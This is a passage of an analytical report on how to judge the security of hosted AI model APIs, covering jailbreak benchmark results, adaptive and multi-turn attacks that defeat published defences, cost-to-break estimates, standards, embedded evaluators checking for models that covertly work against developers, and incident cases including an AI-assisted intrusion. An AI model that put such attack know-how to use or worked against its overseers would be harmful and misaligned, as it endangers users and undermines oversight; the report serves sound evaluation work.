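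Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. The study can't yet establish whether these models recognised the jailbreaks and refused, failed to understand the altered requests, or gave answers that the judge failed to understand.

The main limitation for customers of hosted APIs is that all eight models tested have openly available weights. MLCommons left closed services for later versions because it could not control what providers did with its secret test prompts and because the providers' terms may forbid such testing. It also used only fixed, single-message attacks.

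### Fixed attacks and persistent attackers

A test with a fixed set of attacks is more reliable because it is easy to repeat, but real attackers change their approach when it fails. Cisco compared single-message attacks with attacks that responded to the model's answers, using the same 15 proprietary models for both.

| Model | Success rate, single message | Success rate, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
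| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost the same attack success rate on single messages, but under the longer attacks GPT-5.4's rate is more than twice that of Claude Opus 4.5. The results of the two tests differed by more than 15 points for eight of the 15 models. Under the longer attacks, the rates for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning rose by more than 54 points, while the rates for three versions of Amazon's Nova fell. So a customer can't simply add a safety margin to the single-message score, because the size and even the direction of the difference vary by model.

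Defences often do much worse when the attacker adapts to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks tuned to each one. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. This is about as direct a test as the field has of whether scores against fixed attacks predict the results of a determined attack, and in this test they did not. However, this was also a laboratory test, and the attackers had more time and skill than most people who misuse an API.

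### The cost of breaking a model

Testers can measure how much it costs to find an attack that works, instead of how often a given attack works. Stuart Schechter, who co-wrote the OpenBSD study, proposed in the early 2000s measuring the strength of software by the cost of breaking it, and using rewards to estimate that cost. If a company offers $20,000 for a flaw and nobody claims it, finding one probably costs more than that. This inference holds only if skilled people know about the offer, may legally try, and can't sell the flaw for more elsewhere.

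The measure suits jailbreaks fairly well because it already accounts for repeated attempts. The only difference between an attack that works on the first attempt and one that works on the thousandth is that the second costs more.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four hosted models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimated cost was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

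The $14,000 is a lower limit, so one of the two stronger models might break at $15,000 and the other at $1 million, and they would still share the same place in the ranking. The estimates also cover the cost of finding a jailbreak, which only the first attacker pays. Once somebody publishes it, others can copy it for free until the provider blocks it. A high cost should therefore delay the first break, but it is little help in predicting how many people will misuse the model afterwards.

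A separate index from the security company F5 had the same models at the extremes, with Claude Fable 5 entering at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom (*Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not*, 2026). This agreement suggests that the two testers are measuring something real about the models, but it isn't evidence about later attacks on live services.

Fable 5 shows why the date of a score matters. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 and that the US government restricted it three days later because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic addressed the jailbreak, and the model returned on 1 July. FAR.AI published its leaderboard four weeks after that, so Fable 5's high ranking doesn't show that a test in early June would have given any warning.

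Public challenges provide another estimate. In February 2025 Anthropic invited anyone to attack a demonstration version of Claude guarded by its classifiers, and 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. An earlier private round produced no universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours, but that system refused too many harmless requests for practical use, so here too resistance to attack has to be read alongside usefulness.

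### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, often reports how long its own specialists take to jailbreak a model. The most recent figure is from the spring of 2026, when its team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtain hacking tips, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

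The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart and finds that, for certain kinds of request, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. Computer Weekly reports that the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

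These gains do not extend to all providers or all requests. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team (the staff who simulate attacks), reports that jailbreaking the latest models took between about 30 minutes and five hours, depending on the provider. For requests that companies had worked less to block, it took about ten minutes. Providers concentrate their defences on the worst dangers, so a single figure for a model can mislead a customer whose main worry is, say, abusive messages.

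The number of hours experts need to jailbreak a model seems more meaningful than a percentage on a fixed test, because experts adapt as real attackers would. But each figure usually comes from one search by one team, and search times depend heavily on luck. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, a search that ended after six hours is compatible with an average of about 1.6 to 237 hours. A 40-fold difference between models is hard to explain by luck alone, but a model that took five hours to jailbreak is not clearly stronger than one that took three.

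The experts also become more skilled and keep the tools they build, so six hours in 2026 may reflect a much stronger defence than six hours did in 2024. Automation could have an even larger effect. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does most of the searching, hours of human work may fall sharply while the provider's safeguards stay the same, and computing cost becomes the better measure.

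### Forecasts from small tests

A provider may test a model on a few thousand requests and then receive billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict what will happen at the larger scale when the small test finds nothing wrong. Its method uses the fact that even a request the model almost always refuses has a small chance of getting a harmful answer.

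1. Collect a sample of requests, for instance 1,000, from the same source as the later ones.
2. Estimate each request's chance of producing the harmful answer, even if that chance is tiny.
3. Take the ten requests with the highest chances and fit a line that relates how high a chance is to how rare it is.
4. Extend the line to estimate the highest chance among a much larger number of requests.

The line is straight only after a transformation. With each tenfold increase in requests, the negative logarithm of the highest chance shrinks by a constant factor. Suppose the highest chance is 0.01% among 100 requests and 0.1% among 1,000. The negative logarithm shrinks from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast applies the same factor for each further tenfold increase.

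| Requests | Negative logarithm | Highest chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (observed) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (observed) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

A provider that saw no harmful answers in its test could still expect some requests at full scale to elicit them about once in 50 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested this on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 computer-generated requests for each. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast of the highest chance was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind because they can lead a developer to think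 a model is safer than it is. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that were off by more than a factor of ten must often have been off by much more.

Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence, which takes little computation. A smaller, more realistic experiment sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of dangerous information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any request would produce that information more than half the time.

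This method makes forecasts, and it does much better than assuming that a clean test means a safe model. But the later requests came from the same source as the earlier ones. The method assumes that attackers don't adapt and that people don't start using the model in new ways. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that the first assumption is a serious weakness for jailbreaks. The method may work better for accidental failures, where users aren't trying to find the worst request.

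Helm and colleagues instead used the similarity between models to make their forecast. They gave each new model 50 of 2,622 attack prompts, compared its answers with those of models they had already tested, and predicted whether its attack success rate on all 2,622 would be among the worst quarter. Their summary score was 0.94, where random guessing would get about 0.25 and perfect prediction 1. This method could save testers about 98% of their prompts. However, it predicts the result of a longer version of the same test, with a keyword judge, so any fault in that test carries over to the forecast.

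### The missing comparison with live traffic

None of these studies compares test scores with the number of successful jailbreaks on a live service. Jones and colleagues stopped at 500,000 simulated requests because creating millions or billions would have cost too much. They suggest that developers apply the method to records of past use, which only the provider has.

Even with full access, a provider would have trouble counting successful jailbreaks. Suppose a service receives ten million requests in a day, and 100 of them are successful jailbreaks. Suppose also that its judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones, which is far better than the MLCommons judge did on its labelled answers. The judge would flag 90 jailbreaks and about 100,000 harmless answers. Staff would have to read more than 1,000 flagged answers to find each jailbreak, and they would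 still miss the ten that the judge didn't flag. They could review a random sample of the flagged answers instead, but a sample of 1,000 would contain about one jailbreak, which is too few to compare one month with the next. The count would also exclude customers with zero data retention.

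## Security standards, certificates and outside ratings

A provider can follow a security practice, have an auditor confirm that it does, or receive a score based only on what is visible from outside. Suppose a provider requires its engineers to log in with a hardware key as well as a password. If only the provider says so, customers have to take its word. If an auditor has checked the login records, customers know that the rule held for the accounts in the auditor's sample. A rating firm that scans the provider's websites can't see the rule, though it may notice an old login page that accepts a password alone.

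### What the standards require

Standards relevant to hosted models come from NIST, accountants, international standards bodies, the EU and RAND, an American research institute. They differ in who checks compliance and how much of the API they cover.

| Standard | Who checks | Does it cover a hosted API? |
|---|---|---|
| Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) 1.1 | Usually only the company itself | The writing of its software, but not its daily operation |
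| SP 800-218A, the framework's generative AI profile | Usually only the company itself | The development of the model, but not its operation |
| SOC 2 | An independent accounting firm | If the provider puts it in scope |
| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 and 42001:2023 | A certification body | If the provider puts it in scope |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | No required outside check | Yes |
| Security commitments in the EU's code for general-purpose AI | The European Commission's AI Office | Mainly as a way to reach the model's weights |
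| RAND's security levels | Usually only the company itself | Only as a way to reach the model's weights |

The SSDF lists practices for preparing staff and tools, protecting code from tampering, writing and testing secure programs, and responding to flaws. NIST released version 1.1 in February 2022. Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025) proposed a revision in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* and took comments until 30 January 2026, but NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page still listed 1.1 as the final version in May. Booth and colleagues expect the practices to reduce the number of vulnerabilities in released software and the harm from those that remain. A study of open-source packages, described below, comes fairly close to testing that prediction.

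NIST finished the generative AI profile, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues), in July 2024. It added tasks to the framework such as protecting model weights and checking training data for tampering. According to the Printer Working Group's 2024 document of the same title, the profile covers gathering data, training, evaluating and building the model into other software. It does not cover deployment or operation. A provider could therefore complete every task in the profile and still let too many employees read customers' stored conversations.

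SOC 2 is an audit report that follows criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether the system does its work completely and accurately). The company writes its own controls, and the auditor judges whether they meet the criteria. A Type 1 report describes the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often a year.

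ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for how a company manages security. The company must identify its risks, decide which to accept, and either adopt each of 93 listed controls or explain why it doesn't need it. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year. Since each company decides how much risk to accept, two certified companies can protect the same kind of data very differently. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same method to AI, including its effects on people and the quality of its data, so security is only one part of that standard.

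EN 304 223, from the European standards body ETSI, is the most specific about hosted models. The current version, from December 2025, has 13 principles covering a system from design to disposal. A developer that offers an API to outside customers must protect the system against attacks through that API, for example by limiting how fast customers can query the model. The developer chooses the limit. A limit on each account would have done little against the extraction campaigns that Anthropic reported, which spread their queries over thousands of accounts.

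The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it has to name the kinds of attacker it intends to withstand, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and protect the model's weights against them.

RAND's levels also concern the theft of weights. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, listed 38 ways to steal them, including extraction through an API, and defined five levels by the attackers a company should be able to stop:

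- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professionals looking for easy targets
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders
- SL4: most operations by leading state hacking agencies
- SL5: the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

This makes it unusually easy to refute a company's claim to have reached a level. If a criminal gang stole a model from a company that claimed SL3, the claim would be false. Years without a theft would be weaker evidence that the claim was true, since perhaps no gang tried. A company could also reach SL5 for its weights and still have a flaw in its gateway that showed customers each other's prompts.

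### From a requirement to audit evidence

SOC 2 criterion CC6.2 requires, among other things, that a company remove people's login credentials when they are no longer authorised to use a system. An audit of that requirement might go like this:

1. The provider writes a control that meets the criterion, such as "IT disables a departing employee's accounts within 24 hours."
2. The auditor gets a list of everyone who left during the year, say 300 people, and checks that it is complete.
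3. The auditor picks 25 of them and compares the date each person left with the date on which the login system disabled the account.
4. One account stayed open for three days. The auditor records an exception, and the provider explains what happened.
5. The auditor decides whether the exception is serious enough to mean that the provider failed the criterion. One late account out of 25 might not be.

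This is much better evidence than the provider's word, but it could miss many accounts that stayed open too long, and an intruder needs only one. If 15 of the 300 accounts had stayed open too long, a random sample of 25 would include none of them about 26% of the time.

The test also covers only the accounts on the list. If a contractor's staff are in a different system, or an engineer left behind a program with its own password, the auditor may never see those credentials. Customers are largely responsible for their own API keys, and SOC 2 reports usually list the precautions that the provider expects them to take. The Azure key thefts that Microsoft described could have happened to customers of a provider whose report had no exceptions.

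### Certificates at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic list nearly the same credentials for their APIs.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Type 2 | Types 1 and 2 |
| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | Yes | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Yes | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 27701:2019 (privacy) | Yes | Not listed |

ISO published a new edition of the privacy standard in October 2025, so OpenAI's certificate is for the older one. Anthropic also offers a "HIPAA-ready configuration" for American health data, named after the US health privacy law. This is a product setting backed by a contract, and the US government does not certify companies under HIPAA. Texas has its own programme for cloud services that state agencies use, and the reseller Carahsoft hosts a Level 2 document for Claude that includes the developer API in its description of the service.

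A certificate's scope and dates matter more than its name. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight enterprise products against three audit programmes, so a customer can check the product it buys. According to OpenAI, its latest SOC 2 report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026. The report therefore doesn't cover processing integrity, or whether controls on a feature launched in September 2026 worked.

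The most useful part of a SOC 2 report is probably the list of tests and exceptions, which isn't public. OpenAI's customers can read the report through its trust portal, and Anthropic's can request copies. A provider with a dozen exceptions might have the same badge as one with none. A customer who reads both reports could compare their exceptions, although one auditor may find more problems because it tested more accounts.

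These two companies both hold SOC 2 Type 2 reports and ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 certificates, so none of the three can predict which company will have more breaches. Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms have also held SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates for years. A certificate might still help a customer choose between one of these companies and a small reseller that has never been audited.

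### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026 both companies began letting outside researchers work inside their offices. These researchers see far more than a customer or a rating firm does, but they mostly study how models behave rather than how well the API protects customers' data.

Anthropic's first team of outside evaluators comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, but it decides which passages fall into them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other evaluators, SecureBio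 and the consulting firm Accenture.

METR's first report under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic used its redaction right to withhold most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR described in general terms what was missing, but readers still have to trust its judgement, much as someone who sees a SOC 2 badge has to trust the auditor's.

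OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the scope of several of them:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. It gets training data, monitoring records, test results and versions of models saved during training.
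- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. A second assessment, of the monitors that watch for misbehaviour, is planned.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce will review the company's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

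A team of six from Apollo Research will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

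Transluce has only six weeks to carry out its assessment at OpenAI. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but may not publish results about such models. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also publish a list of the access requests that OpenAI refused, from which outsiders may learn a good deal about the limits of the assessment.

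OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees (MPR News, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

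Money could also affect these assessments. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Companies also pay the SOC 2 auditors and ISO certification bodies that examine them, which creates the same conflict of interest. Professional rules and accreditation offer some protection there, but Anthropic acknowledges that embedded evaluators have no standards yet for access or reporting.

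None of the published scopes for assessments at OpenAI includes API key checks, the separation of customers or the security of stored conversations. Accenture's work for Anthropic comes a little closer because it includes tests of safeguards against misuse. A favourable report from any of these assessors might reassure a customer about model misbehaviour, but it would be poor evidence that the customer's prompts are safe from theft.

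Embedded assessors could still help address the lack of comparable incident records, a problem that affects every measure so far. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If both companies let it count serious security incidents by one definition, it could publish comparable totals without giving details of any attack. METR would need a much wider remit and probably different staff. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, said at a conference in October that reviewers need expertise suited to the system they examine, and that someone who tests only the model can miss the effect of the software around it.

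### Scores from outside

Firms such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard rate companies without access to their internal systems. They work out which internet addresses and domains belong to a company, then scan them for exposed services, outdated software and badly configured encryption. They also collect reports of infected machines that contact known criminal servers, and look for the company's passwords in stolen data. A formula combines these findings into one rating, which is a letter from A to F at SecurityScorecard and a number up to 900 at Bitsight.

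Outside scanning works best for careless mistakes that are visible from the internet. If a provider forgot an old test server and left its database open, a scan might find it before a criminal did. But large services often receive requests through another company's network, which blocks floods of junk traffic and hides the servers behind it, so a scanner may test that company's machines instead of the provider's. It also can't test whether a valid key opens another customer's files, because it has no key, or whether the model follows instructions hidden in an email.

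Security ratings on the same scale can cover very different parts of an AI service, depending on which company is rated. A rating for Microsoft or Google covers a vast number of machines, most of which have nothing to do with AI. A rating for a reseller may cover only its website, although conversations pass through both the reseller's servers and those of the company that runs the model.

Public scorecards rely more on documents and expert opinion. The best known is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. For the July 2025 edition, the institute collected evidence on 33 indicators at seven companies, and a panel of experts graded each company in six areas. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−, while DeepSeek got an F.

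The grades cover subjects such as plans for controlling very capable AI, protection for whistleblowers and openness with governments. Some indicators use the results of jailbreak tests, but none of the six areas is devoted to the security of customers' data. Some of the evidence comes from companies' answers to a survey, so a company that doesn't answer may get a lower grade for the same practices. In answers that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published, OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British AI safety institutes as outside testers of its o3 model, and said that the testers had received early versions as well as the final candidates.

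A customer could reasonably use the index to judge how seriously a company takes the dangers of AI. Using it to predict breaches requires assuming that companies that plan carefully for future risks also manage passwords and servers well. That may be true, but the index doesn't test it. The institute also promotes a cause, which could bias its ratings, just as having a product to sell could bias a rating firm's.

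### Evidence from breaches and insurance claims

The strongest published case for outside scans is a test on ordinary organisations. *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015) tried to forecast security incidents from 258 features that anyone could measure without an organisation's help. Some were signs of poor management, such as mail servers that would forward messages for strangers. Most came from records of spam, phishing and scanning from the organisation's network over the previous two months.

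The study used more than 1,000 incidents from public databases, covering mid-2013 to the end of 2014, and a comparison group of organisations with no reported incident. It built many decision trees from the earlier incidents and combined their votes to forecast later ones. At one setting, this method identified 90% of the organisations that had incidents and wrongly flagged 10% of the others.

These are impressive results, and the design avoids the mistake of comparing today's ratings with past breaches. But the 90% doesn't mean that a flagged organisation has a 90% chance of an incident. Suppose 20 of 1,000 organisations have one in a year:

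- Flagged correctly: 90% of 20 = 18
- Flagged wrongly: 10% of 980 = 98
- Share of flags that are correct: 18 / 116 = 16%

Such a forecast could be useful to an insurer with thousands of customers, because the flagged group would have about eight times the average risk. But if a company dropped every flagged supplier, most of them would not have been about to have an incident. The comparison group probably also included organisations with unreported breaches, so the true error rates are uncertain. Mingyan Liu and another member of the team, Manish Karir, founded a company that sold such forecasts, which gave them a commercial interest in good results.

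Rating firms also report strong relationships between their ratings and breaches. SecurityScorecard has advertised that companies with an F are 13.8 times as likely to have a breach as companies with an A. Even if that is accurate, most companies with an F may have no breach in any given year. If 0.2% of companies with an A had a breach in a year, about 2.8% of those with an F would.

In 2022 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared Bitsight's data on 365,000 organisations with its own records of incidents. It found statistically significant correlations for 14 of Bitsight's measures, including the overall rating. The size of each correlation matters much more to a buyer than its significance. With this many organisations, a correlation of 0.01 would easily be significant, but it would explain only one ten-thousandth of the variation in incidents.

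Marsh McLennan also studied companies' internal practices by comparing clients' answers to security questionnaires with their insurance claims (*Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, 2023). Companies that systematically removed unneeded functions and insecure default settings (hardening) were 5.58 times less likely to have an incident than those that didn't. Companies that used multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password, were only about 1.4 times less likely to have one. It worked properly only when companies used it for all their sensitive data, remote logins and administrator accounts. A yes-or-no question about multi-factor authentication wouldn't show whether a company used it that widely, and a certificate might not either if its scope left out some of the accounts.

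Companies that harden their systems probably also employ better engineers and do other things well, so the ratios don't prove that hardening itself prevents the 82% of incidents implied by a simple reading of 5.58. Clients also filled in the questionnaires themselves, partly to get insurance, so some may have exaggerated.

Coalition, an insurer that scans its customers' networks, reported in 2024 that policyholders with a certain type of Cisco firewall exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim in 2023. This finding is easier to act on than a letter grade because it is about a specific device. But companies with these firewalls may also be larger than average or have more old equipment, which could explain some of the difference in claims. Coalition also sells security services, so it can benefit when customers worry about exposed devices.

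The UK's Cyber Essentials certificate provides the most direct evidence on whether certificates predict security. It requires five basic controls, including firewalls, prompt updates and limits on user accounts. The British government says that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. The difference is large, but businesses choose whether to get certified, and more cautious ones are probably more likely to do so. Most certified businesses are also far smaller and simpler than a company that runs AI models for millions of people.

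### Scorecard practices and vulnerability counts

OpenSSF Scorecard, a free tool from an industry foundation, checks whether open-source projects follow good practices. It uses a project's public records to check, for example, whether a second programmer reviews each change and whether the project has instructions for reporting a flaw. It scores each check from 0 to 10 and takes a weighted average as the project's total. The checks cover roughly the practices that the SSDF recommends.

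In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2023) applied OpenSSF Scorecard to packages on npm and PyPI, the main public libraries for JavaScript and Python. They trained five kinds of statistical model to predict the number of reported vulnerabilities from the scores. The practices most important for the prediction were active maintenance, code review, protection of the main copy of the code against unreviewed changes, and a published security policy.

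However, the models explained only 9% to 12% of the variation in vulnerability counts, a correlation of about 0.30 to 0.35. Packages with higher total scores also had more reported vulnerabilities. The most likely reason is that popular packages follow better security practices and have more people looking for flaws. Zahan and colleagues concluded that other factors probably influence the counts and that both measures need refinement. A better test would use later attacks as the outcome and compare packages with similar numbers of users.

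Scorecard can't assess a provider's gateway, because the code is private. It could assess the free software libraries that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for calling their APIs. A high score for one of those libraries would be mildly reassuring to a developer who installs it, but it would be almost no evidence of how secure the provider's servers are.

### Applying the evidence to a few AI providers

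Most of these studies compared organisations whose security ranged from well run to badly neglected. The leading AI providers all have large security teams, so their scores probably fall in a narrow band near the top. A measure that separates good companies from bad ones can be nearly useless for choosing among good ones, just as height predicts basketball success much better in the general population than among professional players.

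The effect can be large. Suppose a rating has a correlation of 0.5 with some measure of later losses across all companies, and that ratings among AI providers vary only a third as much as they do in general. If the underlying relationship is the same straight line with the same scatter, the correlation among the providers would be:

(0.5 × 1/3) / √(1 − 0.5² + 0.5² × (1/3)²) = 0.19

The rating would then explain about 4% of the differences in losses among providers, compared with 25% among companies in general. Five or six providers are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.19 from zero.

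A rating that accurately predicts insurance claims could still be a poor guide to the failures that API customers care about. More than half of Coalition's claims in 2023 involved fraudulent payments or hijacked email accounts. A provider that paid a false invoice would have a claim, but its API customers would lose nothing. A jailbreak or a slow extraction campaign might never lead to a claim.

Evidence from other industries applies to AI providers better when it concerns particular weaknesses than when it concerns overall scores. An exposed remote-login device or an administrator account without multi-factor authentication gives an intruder a way in at a company in any industry. A customer who learns that a provider has one of these weaknesses should take it seriously, even if the provider has every certificate in the table.

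The evidence should also apply better to small AI companies than to the few leading ones. The 264 vendors that Piao and colleagues studied differ widely in how they handle reports of flaws, so their outside ratings probably vary widely too. A researcher could record those ratings on one date and then track breaches at all the vendors. If 2% of the vendors had a serious breach each year, reaching the 100 events that Collins and colleagues recommend would take about 19 years. At 10% a year, it would take about four.

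## What the measures showed before known incidents

A proper test of these measures on AI vendors would take years, but records of a few incidents are detailed enough to show what a customer could have learned from each measure the day before the incident.

### The OpenAI intrusion of July 2026

*Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) gives the fullest account. The three researchers, from the security start-up Hacktron, suspected that OpenAI's community forum might be a way into its other services, because people can log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. The forum runs on Discourse, a discussion program whose makers also host the forum. On 23 July the researchers began to study how Discourse handles uploaded pictures. Discourse decoded some formats with libheif, a free image-decoding library, and the installed copy lacked a fix that libheif's developers had made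 the year before. The developers had not labelled the change as a security fix, and Debian, the forum's operating system, had not added it to the older version of libheif that it shipped.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July, 05:00–06:00 | The researchers take control of the forum |
| 25 July, 08:00–10:00 | They report the problem to OpenAI through Bugcrowd |
| 25 July, 13:30–15:30 | They enter an employee's account, propose a harmless change in OpenAI's internal code repository and stop testing |
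| 25 July, 22:49 | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed its side |
| 28 July | Discourse publishes an advisory |
| 1 September | OpenAI pays $6,500 |

Besides control of the forum, the researchers needed a second flaw, which was in OpenAI's own login system. According to OffSeq's *AI-Built Exploit and Sign-In Flaw Opened Path to Internal OpenAI Code* (2026), a summary of SecurityWeek's reporting, the tokens this system issued for the forum carried far more permissions than a forum needs. The researchers could therefore take over the ChatGPT accounts of employees who had logged in there. Those accounts also gave access to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which was connected to the internal repository. The whole process took less than 72 hours. Until the fix, someone who controlled the forum could also have taken over the ChatGPT account of any customer who logged in to it.

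Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, cites a Wall Street Journal report in which unnamed sources said the repository contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". OpenAI's review found only limited read access to commits (records of code changes) and to descriptive data about private repositories. Both accounts can be true, because the researchers say they avoided reading anything sensitive. OpenAI narrowed the tokens' permissions and cancelled the affected tokens and sessions. It said its bounty rules had explicitly excluded testing the forum, and that it paid only for the flaw on its own side.

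Cornelißen (2026), in *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto*, checked Hacktron's account against official advisories and found a public CVE record for the image flaw, dated 19 May, 67 days before the intrusion, with a severity score of 7.1. Debian did not release its fix until 8 August. The record was for libheif, so it did not add to OpenAI's count. A scan of Discourse's own dependency list would have missed it too, because libheif comes with the operating system. A scan of the whole server image might have found it, but OpenAI's customers could not run one. The score would not have made the flaw stand out, since about half of all flaws score 7 or more. The login flaw was a misconfiguration on OpenAI's servers, a kind of flaw that OpenAI's policy excludes from CVE identifiers.

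OpenAI's disclosure programme worked well once the report arrived. The company repaired a serious flaw in about 14 hours on a Saturday. The researchers had also messaged friends who worked there, so a stranger's report might have taken longer. Before the report, the programme gave customers no reason to expect trouble. It offered payment and legal protection, and would have scored highly on a checklist. A careful reader might have noticed that the rules excluded a site that accepted OpenAI logins, which deters researchers who follow the rules but doesn't stop criminals.

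Estimates of the cost of breaking in would have gone out of date within two days. Claude Opus 4.8 found the missing fix but failed over several sessions to turn it into a working attack on Discourse's normal configuration. Opus 5, which Anthropic released on the evening of 24 July, succeeded within hours, although the researchers still chose the target and guided the work. Trent (2026) reports in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* that the full campaign, which went on to other companies that use libheif, cost less than $3,000 in model use, excluding the time of three skilled people. Even so, anyone who had taken OpenAI's unclaimed bounties as a sign that breaking in was expensive would have been too optimistic. Trent also argues that a criminal buyer would have paid far more than $6,500 for this access.

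### An open database at DeepSeek

In January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model was attracting worldwide attention, the cloud-security company Wiz examined DeepSeek's systems from the internet. It found about 30 public web addresses, most of them harmless, and within minutes a database that anyone could open without a password. The database held more than a million log entries, dating from 6 January, with users' chats and API keys in plain text. Wiz could have run any query, but says it only listed what was there. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz contacted it, and Fortune (2025) reported the exposure on 31 January. It isn't publicly known whether anyone else had found the database first.

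A rating firm's scanner could have found the database much as Wiz did. The public record doesn't show whether any firm did, or whether DeepSeek's grade fell as a result. A grade combines many findings, so one open database might have lowered it only slightly.

The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek an F in its index in July 2025, six months after the exposure, so the grade was not an advance warning.

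### OpenAI's data at Mixpanel

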